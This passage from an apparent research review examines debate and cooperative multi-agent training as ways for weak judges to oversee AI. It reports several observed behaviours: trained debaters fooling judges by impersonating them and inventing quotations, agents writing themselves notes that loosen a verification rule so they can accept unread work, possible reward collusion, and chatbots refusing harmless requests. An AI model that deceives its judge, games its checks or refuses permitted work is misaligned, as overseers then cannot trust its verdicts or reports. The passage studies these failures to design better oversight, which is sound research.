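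Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time when it read debates and 75% when it read speeches by two consultants who never saw each other's. The judge was as accurate in debates with one round of speeches, where neither debater could reply, as in debates with two. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from hearing both sides rather than from the debaters answering each other. This experiment also assigned debaters their sides, so unlike the later mathematics experiments, it can't show whether training makes a debater choose true answers.

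Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper method to test whether the critic needs training. In *best-of-N* sampling, a model writes several answers and keeps the one that scores highest. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker Qwen model scored the debates. The researchers could then separately vary how strongly they selected for good solutions, criticisms and replies, and measure how each changed the accuracy of the chosen solution. Generating the debates for one problem cost about $500, and the main experiment covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

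On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone yielded more convincing but less accurate ones. Adding a critic reversed this. Letting the solver reply helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Selecting the most damaging of ten criticisms, rather than using an ordinary one, made no measurable difference on any of the three tasks. However, the method could have missed small effects, and the researchers suggest that the problems may have been too easy or the selection too weak.

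In a follow-up analysis posted with the study, scoring each solution by its average result against several critics helped a great deal, while scoring it by its worst result usually helped little. This suggests that the critics act more like second opinions than opponents.

In one of the study's examples, the judge was right for the wrong reason. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, the answer is 5, but the program gives 6. A weaker critic also calculated 6, so it wrongly passed the program on this case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critic correctly rejected the program but miscalculated the answer as 4. It still won, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero.

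Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about fixed critics. In their preliminary runs, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Both findings could be true, because a fixed critic might cope when Alice's best answer is chosen from 20 but fail when she is trained for a long time over many problems. Choosing among 20 answers to one problem puts much less pressure on the judge, and it can't teach Alice a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge.

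### Rewards for helping the judge

Lechner and colleagues showed that in some theoretical cases adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge, and they defined a cooperative version. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal proposed a mixed-sum rule. But a search of preprints in October 2026 found no run that trained any collaborative or mixed-sum debaters against a weak judge, and no direct comparison with zero-sum training.

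Kenton and colleagues ran two smaller, related tests. In preliminary runs, they allowed debates to end in a draw, and the results were similar to or worse than training without a critic. In another test, they kept Alice fixed and rewarded Bob when he led the judge to the true verdict, whether that meant supporting her solution or attacking it. This gave Bob the same aim as the judge but required known answers, and his reward rose only slowly.

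Bob learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for doing it himself. He had difficulty getting a less capable judge to believe him, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or because it rarely changed its first impression. A debater that shares the judge's aim may therefore still fail to inform it. Kenton and colleagues warn against comparing these rewards directly with those in the main experiment, so we can't tell from this test whether Bob would have learned faster with an opposed reward.

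### Two agents trained to improve one answer

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two agents with compatible rewards on a different problem. A chatbot should refuse dangerous requests but answer harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to steal someone's heart. One agent answers the user, and a second labels the answer as unsafe, an unnecessary refusal, or satisfactory. If the answer isn't satisfactory, the second agent gives advice and the first revises the answer.

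A separate language model labels every answer in training. The answering agent receives 1 if the answer is safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The advising agent's main reward is the revised answer's score minus the original's, so it receives 1 for advice that repairs a bad answer, −1 for advice that spoils a good one, and 0 for advice that doesn't change the score. This reward counts only if the advising agent labelled the original answer correctly. Without that condition, the advising agent's labels became less accurate during training.

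The agents started as two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows averages over three sets of adversarial requests and two sets of harmless ones.

| System | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| One agent, trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Two agents, prompted only | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Two agents, only the adviser trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Two agents, both trained | 3.7% | 7.6% |

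Training both agents gave the best result on both measures. It also taught the adviser when not to intervene. On ordinary requests, the prompted adviser intervened 42.6% of the time and the trained one 6.7%. The content of the advice mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a standard sentence based on the correct label, the agents still refused 16.6% of harmless requests, perhaps because a model needs a reason before it will write something that looks risky.

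The adviser's reward could in principle encourage a kind of collusion. The adviser gets no reward for improvement when the first answer is good, but gets 1 when it repairs a bad one, so the pair's combined reward is higher if the first agent makes mistakes on purpose. Training didn't produce this collusion. It scored the first agent on its own answers, including its first drafts, and those improved.

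In *The Alignment Waltz*, the model that sets the rewards sees the user's request and the answer but no arguments from the adviser, so the paper's test differs from oversight by a weak judge. In debate, Bob argues directly to the judge and can win by misleading it. Zhang and colleagues also treat their judge's labels as the truth, while the debate experiments compare verdicts with known answers, which is how the researchers discovered that their judges were being fooled. *The Alignment Waltz* shows that two agents can learn to cooperate when a fixed source of reward is good enough, but not what they would learn if it had weaknesses they could exploit.

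Other collaborative training relies on known answers. *MADA-RL* (2026), for instance, describes critics that read several models' answers and then give their own. The critics get the highest reward for being right when most of those answers were wrong.

### Accurate feedback can discourage checking

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that check each other's work and share a reward for correct verdicts. An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner did it. In the main test, the log is too long to send, so the rules permit only rejection.

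The partner's work is correct about 87% of the time, and each correct verdict earns 10. Accepting work without the log therefore earns 8.7 on average, while obeying the rule earns 1.3. Over ten rounds, the agents noticed this and wrote notes to themselves that loosened the rule. Both agents accepted unread work in 65% of rounds before any training. Neither planned to deceive anyone, and the feedback they received was accurate.

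A penalty for accepting bad work can fix this only if it is large enough. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. If the partner is right with probability p, the penalty must exceed (4p − 2)/(1 − p) to make rejection worthwhile, which is about 11 when p is 0.87 and 36 when p is 0.95. The mixed-sum rule for debate, which penalises both debaters for an error they agreed on, may face a similar difficulty. The more reliable Alice becomes, the safer it is for Bob to agree without checking, and the larger the penalty needed to deter him.

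Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward based on evidence. Without the log, an agent gets 0 for rejecting work and −1 for accepting it, whether or not the work was right. With the log, it gets 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. After fewer than 200 training interactions, joint acceptance of unread work fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable drop in the agents' performance on their own tasks. When the log was short enough to send, the agents also accepted work based on it more often than before training, so they hadn't just learned to reject everything.

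A simple program can check whether a log arrived complete, and no agent can change the result by arguing. Debates rarely include anything so easy to check. A designer could reward Bob for quoting the line he objects to or for supplying a test case, but someone would still have to decide whether his objection was sound.

### Separating the causes of failure

Bob's refusal to concede comes mainly from the opposed reward. It appeared in both teams' runs, with stronger and weaker judges, and despite a prompt that told him to be honest. The reward gives him a reason to try a false objection, and the judge determines whether it works. If no false objection could fool the judge, Bob would gain nothing from either attacking or endorsing a correct solution.

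A weak judge is enough to cause other failures. Alice learned to impersonate the judge when she had no opponent, and consultants who trained alone became more persuasive without becoming more informative. Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then deteriorated faster, and Bob began to invent quotations and claim that Alice had misread the problem. Carro and colleagues, who surveyed the training experiments in October 2026, call preventing exploitation of the judge an open challenge. Removing competition wouldn't solve the problem, since Alice impersonated the judge without an opponent.

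Bob can make the late reversal, praising a solution and then condemning it, only if he has two turns and the last word. In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, he had the last word but only one turn, so he couldn't do this. Giving Alice a final reply made no difference with their ordinary judge. With the weakened judge, it made her considerably more accurate, nearly matching her accuracy with the ordinary judge and no reply. But she used the turn partly to accuse Bob in capital letters, so the last word may have given her some of the advantage it had given him. The reply also lengthened the debate, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from Alice speaking last.

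None of these experiments changed the reward while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would train debaters on the same problems, with the same judge, word limit and order of turns, under three rewards: one that is strictly opposed, one that gives both debaters zero when Bob agrees, and one that also penalises them for errors they agreed on. If the second reward stopped Bob's false attacks but made him overlook more real mistakes, researchers could measure how many more mistakes he caught under the opposed reward, and whether the joint penalty led him to catch them again.
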